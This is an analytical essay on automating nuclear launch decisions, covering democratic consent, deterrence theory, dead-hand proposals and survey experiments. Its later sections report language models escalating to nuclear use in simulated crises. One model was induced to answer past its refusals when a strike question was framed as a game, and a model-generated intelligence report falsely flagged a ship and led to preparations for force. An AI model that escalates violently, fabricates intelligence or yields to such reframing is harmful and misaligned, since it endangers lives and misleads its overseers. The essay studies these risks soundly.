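A mistaken American launch would have killed Soviet citizens first, and fallout would have reached countries that were not involved in the conflict. None of these people could vote in an American referendum. The principle that people should consent to grave risks, taken literally, would give them a say, so a purely national vote cannot satisfy it. American voters might not vote to protect them either. Blair cites a survey in which the public would tolerate the deaths of a hundred foreign civilians to save one American soldier.

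Each country's public is also at risk from the other country's launch system. In 1970 York asked the senators how good Soviet computers were at recognising false alarms, and whether the Soviet Union could build a trigger that was both fast enough and safe enough. He said that bad answers would make Americans less secure, and that Americans had no way to ensure good ones. He concluded that the only solution was to design both countries' forces so that neither needed a hair trigger. A treaty against automatic launch, ratified by each country's legislature, would come nearer to consent by everyone at risk than any national vote could, provided that each legislature was free to refuse, which the Supreme Soviet was not.

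Allies have had somewhat more influence. NATO's rules gave "special weight" to the views of any member if the alliance would use nuclear weapons on or from its territory. In October 1983 Britain's defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, told Parliament that no nuclear weapon would be fired from British bases unless both the prime minister and the US president agreed. These were arrangements between governments about particular uses. They show that a nuclear power can let foreigners share in a decision, but they gave people in the target country no say.

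An informed public might also choose automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country without an automatic system faces a 0.2 per cent chance of a deliberate nuclear attack each year. The system would cut that to 0.05 per cent but add a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch. The total yearly risk would fall to about 0.15 per cent, and a sensible voter could support the system. If the chance of a mistaken launch were instead 0.3 per cent, the total would rise to about 0.35 per cent. Nobody can measure these chances well enough to rule out either case.

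Voters may decide they do not want to be asked. In April 1962 the Swiss rejected a ban on nuclear weapons by 65 per cent to 35. In May 1963 they voted on a proposal to give the people the final decision on whether the Swiss army should acquire such weapons, and 62 per cent turned it down, leaving the matter to the government. Only men could vote at the time, and Switzerland never built a bomb, but this is a rare case in which citizens voted on something very like the consent argument.

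The consent argument shows only that the public should decide, so people who accept it must also accept automatic launch if voters approve it. Someone who thinks automatic launch is wrong whatever voters want needs an argument that also limits what majorities may do. Such an argument might appeal to the rights of the foreigners whom the missiles would kill.

### Four ways to ask

| Form of consent | Who agrees | Can it stop a deployment? | Can it deal with secrets? |
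|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | The voters | Only where the law makes the result binding | Hardly at all |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot | Only if the legislature agrees to follow it | To some extent, after vetting |
| Disclosure to a committee | A few legislators | Only if the law gives them a veto | Yes |
| Statute | A majority of the legislature | Yes, and courts may enforce it | Partly, through classified briefings |

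Large numbers of Americans have already voted on nuclear weapons. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, the researcher who expected the Pentagon to stop short of full automation, wrote a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on this "freeze" endorsed it. In the autumn of 1982 it was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the local votes.

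The freeze votes show that a referendum on nuclear policy is practical and that people will take part. They are a weaker precedent for consent, because they were not binding. The Reagan administration sent officials to campaign against the freeze and continued its military build-up. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but no freeze followed. The ballots also covered the number and types of weapons, not how quickly a president might fire them. Polls at the time found that most people favoured a freeze, but not one that locked in a Soviet advantage, and voters could not express that condition on a yes-or-no ballot.

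Referendums elsewhere have had more effect. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station. The noes won by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and the plant never operated. That was a direct vote on deployment, though keeping the plant's design secret was never an issue. Voters can also attach terms to their consent. In Spain's 1986 referendum, 57 per cent voted to stay in NATO on terms that included a ban on nuclear weapons on Spanish soil.

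Dahl preferred a smaller body of citizens, and suggested choosing them at random to study a nuclear question and report what the public would think if it had the same chance to learn. *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) describes this "minipopulus" as perhaps a thousand people who would deliberate for about a year. They could hold hearings and commission research, with specialists to advise them. The group would supplement the legislature.

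A larger assembly is more likely to reflect the public's view. Suppose that 45 per cent of the public would support an automatic system after studying it. A majority of a random group of twelve would still support it about 26 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of the time for a random group of a thousand. These figures hold only if the people who accept the invitation are typical and the organisers brief them fairly. Fair briefing is hard to guarantee when the Pentagon holds most of the facts. A thousand people also could not keep a secret for a year, so an assembly would suit the general question of whether a machine should ever be able to fire without approval, but would be a bad place to examine a particular design.

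A committee of legislators could examine the design. Stone's proposal concerned first use, but it shows how such a committee might have real power. The law would forbid the defence secretary to carry out an order for first use until the secretary of state had confirmed the committee's approval. A president who wanted to break the law would have to persuade both secretaries to break it too. The Federation of American Scientists hoped that members would also learn from serving, and that those who looked "closely into the nuclear abyss" would come to favour stronger conventional defences. A similar law could cover deployment by forbidding money or orders for an automatic system until the committee had voted.

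Secret approval by a committee of a few legislators is better than none, but it falls well short of public consent. The public would not know what the committee had agreed to on its behalf. Members could not explain their votes, so voters could not judge them. The committee would also depend on the executive's honesty, which Congress could not count on in the 1980s, when Weinberger refused to return Blair's report.

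A statute comes closest to public consent. Legislators would debate it in public, voters could hold them to account for it, and courts would have a specific rule to enforce. The law could also expire after a few years, so that Congress had to decide again. Its effect would depend on its wording. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes banning artificial intelligence from making nuclear launch decisions "regardless of human oversight", and banning or tightly limiting its use for nuclear advice, because a rule that only requires a human in the loop does not cover the software advising that human.

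Legislators would have to ask how much time there is to decide as well as who decides. By 1969 the Army had repeatedly assured Congress that its missile defence could not fire without authorisation from the highest level. York welcomed the requirement but explained why a system that had to fire at exactly the right second would struggle to meet it. Reagan's missile shield made the problem worse. According to a magazine article in the files of the Reagan Library (2025), the shield would have to start work "literally within seconds", since an enemy missile's engines burn for only about five minutes. An assurance that the president must approve means little if there is no time to reach him. A law on launch on warning that required only a human decision would have the same gap, because a president deciding in two minutes from one screen would satisfy it. To close the gap, Congress would have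 to specify what evidence is required before an irreversible launch, up to and including a confirmed nuclear explosion.

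## Would automation make nuclear threats more believable?

A law that guaranteed a president the evidence and the freedom to hold fire would make a mistaken launch less likely. It could also weaken a threat, because an enemy might count on the president to use that freedom. The strongest strategic argument for automation is that it solves this problem. A government's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would destroy its own country, but a machine that will carry out the threat regardless removes that doubt.

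The economist Thomas Schelling developed the underlying idea, which first came to him as a graduate student. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees them burning knows this. Strategists often illustrate the idea with a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window, so that he can no longer swerve.

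### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has seized a small country and warns a rival that it will use nuclear weapons if the rival intervenes. The invented numbers below show how good or bad each outcome would be for the two governments.

| Outcome | Attacker | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | +10 | −10 |
| The rival intervenes and the attacker holds fire | −10 | +10 |
| The rival intervenes and the attacker fires | −1,000 | −1,000 |

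If a person controls the attacker's weapons, the rival can predict that the attacker will hold fire after an intervention, because losing its prize (−10) is better than a nuclear war (−1,000). The rival therefore intervenes, and the threat fails. If a machine is certain to fire when the rival intervenes, the rival must choose between staying out (−10) and nuclear war (−1,000). It stays out, and the attacker wins because it has given up the choice to hold fire.

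On these numbers, the machine could keep the rival out even if the rival thought it was almost certainly a bluff. If the rival thinks there is a probability *p* that the machine exists and will work, intervening is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* on average. That is worse than the −10 from staying out once *p* rises above 20/1,010, or about 2 per cent.

### Retaliation and coercion

Machines could make two different kinds of threat more believable. One is a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack. An enemy probably wouldn't doubt that the country wants to hit back, but may doubt that it can after losing its leaders and communications. Perimeter addressed that doubt. The other is a threat to use nuclear weapons over something much less than a nuclear attack, such as a rival's intervention in a conventional war. The rival knows the country can fire, but may doubt that it would be mad enough to.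 The worked example covers this coercive threat.

In a 1960 book excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined a buried device that could destroy all human life, wired to a computer that would trigger it if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Apart from the danger of coding errors, it looked like an ideal deterrent to a direct attack. He then imagined giving the computer enough information about world affairs to enforce a published "criminal code" for the Soviet Union, with the end of the world as the penalty for any violation.

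Kahn thought both machines unacceptable. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own, and the first paragraph of each side's code would probably forbid the other side's machine. If deterrence failed, the machines would kill too many people and would do so "too automatically". He had once worried that some colonel would order one, but everyone he discussed the idea with rejected it.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

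In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists proposed an automated system for retaliation (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*). They argued mainly that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, choose a reply and send the order. They pointed to stealthy cruise missiles, which are hard to detect, and to hypersonic cruise missiles, which might hit a target six minutes after launch.

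They considered four options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to attack. It could station missiles near its enemies' borders, so that they too had little warning and might agree to arms control. Or it could build a system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, without waiting for an explosion.

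In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin presented an automated launch system as one risky option among several and acknowledged that artificial intelligence had failed many times. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) was more definite and described a system with two modes. Soon after an election, the president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a reply to each. When an attack came, the system would remind the president of that choice in manual mode, or carry it out in automatic mode. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary. This adds Schelling's argument about making threats believable to the earlier argument about how little time the president would have to decide.

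This is very close to the "pre-programmed President" that Herbert York warned senators about in 1970. Lowther and McGiffin see it as an advantage because a president who has thought about the options in peacetime may choose better than one who first sees them with missiles in the air. They are right to worry about preparation, since they write that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises. But rehearsals and the manual mode would provide most of that benefit without letting a machine launch weapons.

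To prevent errors, the proposal is to have several differently designed algorithms assess the same data, with a person stepping in if the algorithms disagree. This is compared in the proposal to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes do not line up. As with two sensors, the safeguard works only if the algorithms fail independently, but they would all depend on the same data.

### Is there really less time?

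*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a reply by an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the premise. Russia's Avangard glider can dodge missile defences, but over a long distance it flies more slowly than an ordinary missile and so gives a president more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities but could not reach a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment already put the time for a submarine's ballistic missile as low as five minutes, so the six-minute weapon would make an old problem more common.

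Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that a country that can retaliate later has less need to hurry, even if time were shorter. Lowther and McGiffin answer that riding out an attack means accepting many American deaths first. That is true, but launching on warning does not stop the incoming warheads, so if deterrence fails, the people under them die either way. O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to keep someone able to give orders, such as mobile command posts and letters of last resort. In Britain, each prime minister writes such a letter to tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

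The critics also doubted that a machine would assess an attack correctly. Horowitz noted that no country has ever fought a nuclear missile war, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. O'Brien added that an enemy could feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy many of those sensors once it began. A launch system might therefore have to work with false or missing data, unlike the program Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned, which plays the board game Go better than any person but always has the position of every piece.

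The Pentagon showed no interest. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and called himself a strong supporter of military AI, had read the proposal and answered, "No. We do not," according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He had not changed his mind by 2025, when he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that launch decisions should remain with human leaders alone. Peter W. Singer of the New America Foundation told Motherboard that he was most alarmed by a different part of the article, the option of striking first on intelligence of a coming attack.

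Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, also rejected a dead hand but thought mockery was a poor response to the idea. They wanted an overdue public debate about which parts of the command system could safely use machine learning. The participants they had in mind were mainly technical experts, many of them in Silicon Valley, rather than voters.

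### The experiments on Parliament and the British public

None of these writers had evidence on whether an automated threat would frighten anyone more than an ordinary one. Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Horowitz tested the coercive kind of threat in three survey experiments, reported in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to suit the results.

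In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still under Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member which Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch for himself. In the other, he announces that artificial intelligence will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

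Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured whether they believed the threat. They also said how much they would support Britain joining other NATO forces in crossing it, which measured whether the threat worked.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
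| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Automated and human-controlled versions | Each person read one | Each person read one | Each person read both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would fire | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
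| Effect on the perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. The automated version stated outright that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include an override. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer clear.

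The MPs showed the reverse pattern. They were no more inclined to believe the automated threat, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so leaned towards avoiding the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second would not involve a more believable threat.

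The MPs' result is also fragile. The nine-point gap amounts to about ten people in a group of 117. If automation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 2 per cent of the time. That is low but not negligible, given that the survey tested three outcomes and found an effect on one.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make the public see Russia as more threatening, support higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. The first survey found no significant effect on any of these. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that an explicit nuclear threat, even without automation, had already pushed opinion about as far as it would go.

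### What changed between the versions

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier draft of the published article, gave equal attention to a third version of the scenario, in which Putin warns NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. The published article leaves this version to an appendix. The MPs' average estimate that Russia would fire was 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, making the threat explicit moved MPs by 0.39 points and automating it moved them by a further 0.18. Most of the effect on MPs came from naming nuclear weapons, which any leader can do without building an automated launch system.

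The draft's abstract claimed an advantage for automated threats only "in a limited set of circumstances", but the published abstract drops that qualification. The article is more cautious than the draft about how hard a test the scenario provides. The draft called it a relatively hard test because NATO had promised to defend Estonia and Russia had not carried out its earlier nuclear threats. The article adds reasons why the test might be easy, such as Russia's history with Perimeter, and calls it a fair test instead.

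Schwartz and Horowitz summarised the work for a wider audience in their August 2026 essay *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. The essay gives the public's increase in belief as over 13 points, while the article reports 12.3 for the first survey. The higher figure may come from the second survey, since the essay mentions a sample of more than 1,000. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects as "meaningful but modest" and stress that many respondents did not change their views.

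### From a questionnaire to a crisis

The two versions differ only in who or what controls the launch, and participants are randomly assigned to read one, so the difference in their answers is very probably due to automation. No historical case could show this, since no government is known to have made a nuclear threat backed by automated launch. There is some reason to think that politicians answer much as the public does. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which the two groups usually reacted the same way, although the MPs in their own study did not follow this pattern when judging whether the threat was believable.

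The scenario, however, tells respondents that intelligence agencies have confirmed the machine is on, which removes the largest doubt a real government would have. In the essay, Schwartz and Horowitz explain that this would be hard to establish because no country would share the program's source code, leaders dislike giving up control, and a government that could gain from the threat without running the risk would have every reason to bluff. They expect the claim to be most convincing from a leader who is losing a war or an autocrat who does not trust his own army. The worked example suggests that a small suspicion might be enough, but the surveys did not test this because they gave respondents no reason to doubt that the machine was on.

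Respondents also did not behave like the rival in that example, who gives way at a 2 per cent risk. In the first survey, most people who read an explicit threat thought that Russia would probably fire, yet between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing the line. They may have cared far more about defending an ally than the example's invented numbers imply, or a percentage typed into a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how someone would act on that belief in a real crisis. A prime minister would have advisers, allies and days of messages from Moscow, and could look for a response that the machine was not programmed to punish.

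The surveys also cover only the target of the threat. Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that leaders rarely bind themselves as Schelling's theory recommends, because they want to be able to avoid a disastrous war. According to *Untied Hands*, leaders in the Berlin, Taiwan Strait and Cuban crises tried to control the risk of escalation rather than deliberately create it. Both findings can be true, since an automated threat might work on its target and leaders might still refuse to make one because they do not want to be trapped by it.

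### The price of a believable threat

Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch systems extremely dangerous and advise NATO countries never to build them, though they also find that the systems may work as threats. These views are consistent because the threat gains its force from the fact that nobody can stop the machine, even when firing would be a disaster, and this also means that nobody can stop it when the alarm is false. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the software that contributed to fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the automated trading that helped to wipe out vast sums on the stock market within minutes in 2010, before the market recovered. They also fear that a hacker could set off a launch.

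The worked example can include this risk by adding a probability *q* that the machine fires by mistake before the crisis ends. If the rival stays out, the attacker's expected payoff is 10(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, compared with −10 if it has no machine and the rival intervenes. The machine is worth having only if *q* is below about 2 per cent. The American false alarms showed that nobody can measure such a probability with any confidence.

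The risk of a false alarm would probably be higher for coercion than for retaliation, because smaller triggering acts resemble more innocent events. Perimeter's sensors looked for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The machine in the survey would have to recognise the deployment of NATO strike aircraft during a war, in a region where NATO aircraft fly all the time.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself push the target to back down, but they asked about a mistaken launch that happens even though NATO has respected the line. Backing down would protect against such a launch only if Russia then switched the machine off. Otherwise the fear gives NATO a reason to attack or sabotage the machine, and Kahn thought many people would find a doomsday machine more provocative than anything short of an attack.

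### Binding the public

A government that gives up its power to stop an automated launch also takes that power away from its citizens. If a legislature could halt the system during a crisis, an enemy might wait for it to do so, and the threat would be less believable. A government that wants its threat to be believed therefore has a motive to prevent its own people from stopping the system once it is running.

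The leader and the public may also disagree about whether the gamble is worth taking. In the worked example, losing the crisis harms the attacking country by 10. Suppose it would harm the leader by 200, because he would lose power and perhaps his life. He would then gain from the machine if the chance of a mistaken launch was below about 21 per cent, while his country would gain only if it was below 2 per cent. Between those figures, he gains by exposing his people to a risk they would be right to refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz expect the temptation to be strongest for leaders in this position, who are losing on the battlefield and have little left to lose.

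The strategic argument does not rule out asking the public beforehand. The enemy has to know about the machine anyway, and a law passed after open debate might be more convincing than a leader's announcement. But under Lowther and McGiffin's plan, the president would choose the replies with advisers after the election, and no one outside the executive would have a role in the decision.

A vote by representatives might not reflect the public's view of the danger either. In the surveys, ordinary people thought a mistaken launch markedly more likely when a computer was in control, but MPs did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the questions concerned a Russian system and the MPs' survey was small and differently designed. If British voters and MPs differed in the same way over a British system, Parliament could approve it in good faith while underestimating the risk that worried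 voters most.

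## Artificial intelligence in today's warning and command systems

The automated threat in the British surveys was imaginary, and no government has said that it lets artificial intelligence order a nuclear launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that people will stay in control of that decision. The software now entering warning and command systems has more limited tasks, such as detecting missiles, sorting data and advising the people who decide. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a program works out rules from many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

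### What the three powers have disclosed

American warning computers already detect and track possible missiles for people to assess. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects that would have software do more of the sorting. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. These development plans do not show that either tool is in service.

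In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) argue that nuclear uses of artificial intelligence are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on some of them, such as protecting the nuclear command system against hackers, but the department is mainly adopting artificial intelligence for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used such tools for intelligence and planning in the 2026 war with Iran.

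A president judges whether an alarm is plausible largely from ordinary intelligence reports, so software used to prepare those reports can influence a nuclear decision even if it isn't part of the nuclear command system.

The American promise of 2022 to keep a human in the loop and the joint statement by China and the United States in November 2024 both rule out letting a machine decide to launch, but not using one to inform the president about what is happening. Little is publicly known about which parts of the American warning system use machine learning, how often those parts are wrong, or how their results would reach the president. The decision-support tool that the Pentagon was developing in 2019 is an obvious place to look for answers.

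Even less is public about Russia and China. The report that artificial intelligence runs the central component of Perimeter remains unconfirmed. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, writes that Beijing is building capabilities "while declining to define the limits". It finds that Moscow has concentrated on hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, both of which leave an opponent less time to check an alarm. Participants in ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* argued that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. Russian planners might agree, given Soviet fears of decapitation, but that is not evidence of what Russia has built.

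### Advice that shapes a decision

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to produce an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN revealed the incident in September, and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats it as a near miss between two nuclear powers. The title's claim that war was close rests on a guess about how China would have responded. Even so, the incident shows that a false report can lead a military to prepare to use force even when people are formally in charge.

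Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, contrasts this case with the popular image of the human in the loop as someone like Stanislav Petrov. Petrov's crew had a live satellite picture that did not match the computer's alarm. An officer who reads a fluent written report has nothing comparable to check it against unless someone goes back to the evidence behind it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in an experiment published in 2024, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Some had advice from a computer or a human analyst. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust the computer. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those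 who knew the most. The participants were civilians with nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show how large the bias would be in a trained warning crew, but it suggests that a brief introduction to such tools might leave officers more trusting than no introduction.

Automation bias can cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is wrong in one report in 100 and a sceptical analyst catches nine in ten of its mistakes. One false report in 1,000 then gets through. An improved tool is wrong in only one report in 500, but the analyst has so rarely seen it fail that he catches just one mistake in ten. About 1.8 false reports in 1,000 then get through, nearly twice as many as before. The Soviet officers who distrusted their equipment in the 1970s had some protection against this bias.

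A tool that combines data can also hide signs of an error. During the false alarm of June 1980, officers grew suspicious partly because displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Software that merged those displays into a single best estimate would have hidden the disagreement. Designers can avoid this by showing which sensors support an assessment and which do not, though a president with six minutes to decide may see only the summary.

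Confidence scores carry a similar danger. When a machine-learning program rates a detection as 99 per cent likely to be an attack, the score reflects how closely the detection resembles the simulated attacks in the program's training data. That data also includes ordinary days, but few examples of a grave crisis, when forces move in unusual ways and an enemy may be jamming the sensors. The score can therefore stay high in the conditions that the training data covers least. Agahi adds that software good at detecting launches may still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

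### Numbers too large to feel

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that artificial intelligence could contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or giving false information. Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Lin is a specialist in security technology. Their analysis, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026, looks at the person who receives AI advice.

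Their main concern is "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. They report a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and spare American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians, and by 27.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many.

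The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one of the two nuclear options rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. A decision-support program that lists and ranks a president's options also determines which options are compared, so adding an extreme option could make a lesser nuclear strike more attractive even if every figure on the screen is correct.

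That experiment did not involve artificial intelligence, and its subjects were members of the public under no time pressure, so the link to software is plausible but was not tested. Slovic and Lin expect warnings, images and interpretations to arrive faster than anyone can absorb them. In their example, a program correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes this as a sign of possible preparations. They also fear that such exchanges will speed up spirals of escalation. This resembles the chain of alerts that Borning feared, and faster detection on both sides would leave less time to interrupt it.

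### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when playing or advising national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts earlier simulations in which most of the models tested occasionally turned to violent or nuclear escalation. In the most discussed recent simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers.

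Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose action had changed.

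At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack followed in 76 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which varied in size. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
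|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, in games without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, in games with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The effect of deadlines matters most for launch decisions, which always have one. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game. A test without time pressure would have made the model look much safer than it proved to be under a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

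The figures for all-out war are less informative because they rest on only three cases. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's cases to the accident rule, although some of his footnotes describe them as the model's choice. Only Gemini, in the third case, clearly chose all-out war. A critical essay made the point with the mock headline *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, compared with a model's decision. The headline is accurate about the games but would be absurd as a claim about the world, because a game's designer decides how often accidents happen in it.

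Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published a much larger and differently designed test than Payne's in August 2026. International relations specialists wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team put real countries in the decision-maker's role. Eight American and Chinese models each answered 9,514 prompts five times, choosing from a fixed list of responses, which gave about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose nuclear threats between 8 and 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

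Part of the gap between Payne's 95 per cent and this 2 per cent arises because Payne counted games rather than individual choices. An average game contained about 31 choices. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9 per cent of the time, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, and each choice were independent, about 45 per cent of such games would include a nuclear strike. Reaching 95 per cent would take a rate of about 9 per cent per choice. Payne's games were therefore more escalatory, but by much less than the two percentages suggest. They also gave the models an opponent who hit back, a position to win or lose, and a range of limited nuclear strikes to choose from.

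Inconsistency is the more troubling result for anyone considering a language model as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something milder on others. An official who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

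Details of the question also changed the answers. Models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect the two countries' real policies. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, although language should matter less than the country being advised. The test gave nine models the same nine-round history of a fictional dispute and varied only the language. Refusals are evidently a weak safeguard, since several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

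Other games have turned out more peacefully. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. Over several turns, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected escalation because of Payne's work, and they began changing the scenario to find out what would produce it.

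### From a game to a command post

None of these simulations reproduces a real command system. The models had no radar or satellite data to interpret, and they mostly had to decide how to respond to a rival, whereas the central question in a false alarm is whether an attack is happening. Playing a prime minister is a very different task from classifying heat signatures, as a warning program does. No model in Payne's games had a human superior who could overrule it, and he notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their test cannot show whether experts would have been more cautious or more consistent.

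The simulations are better evidence about advice. They show that a model can present nuclear threats as an ordinary option, that a deadline can sharply change its recommendations, and that good behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. Each result comes from particular model versions, some of which their makers have replaced. A military would add its own instructions, documents and software, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing that complete system separately.

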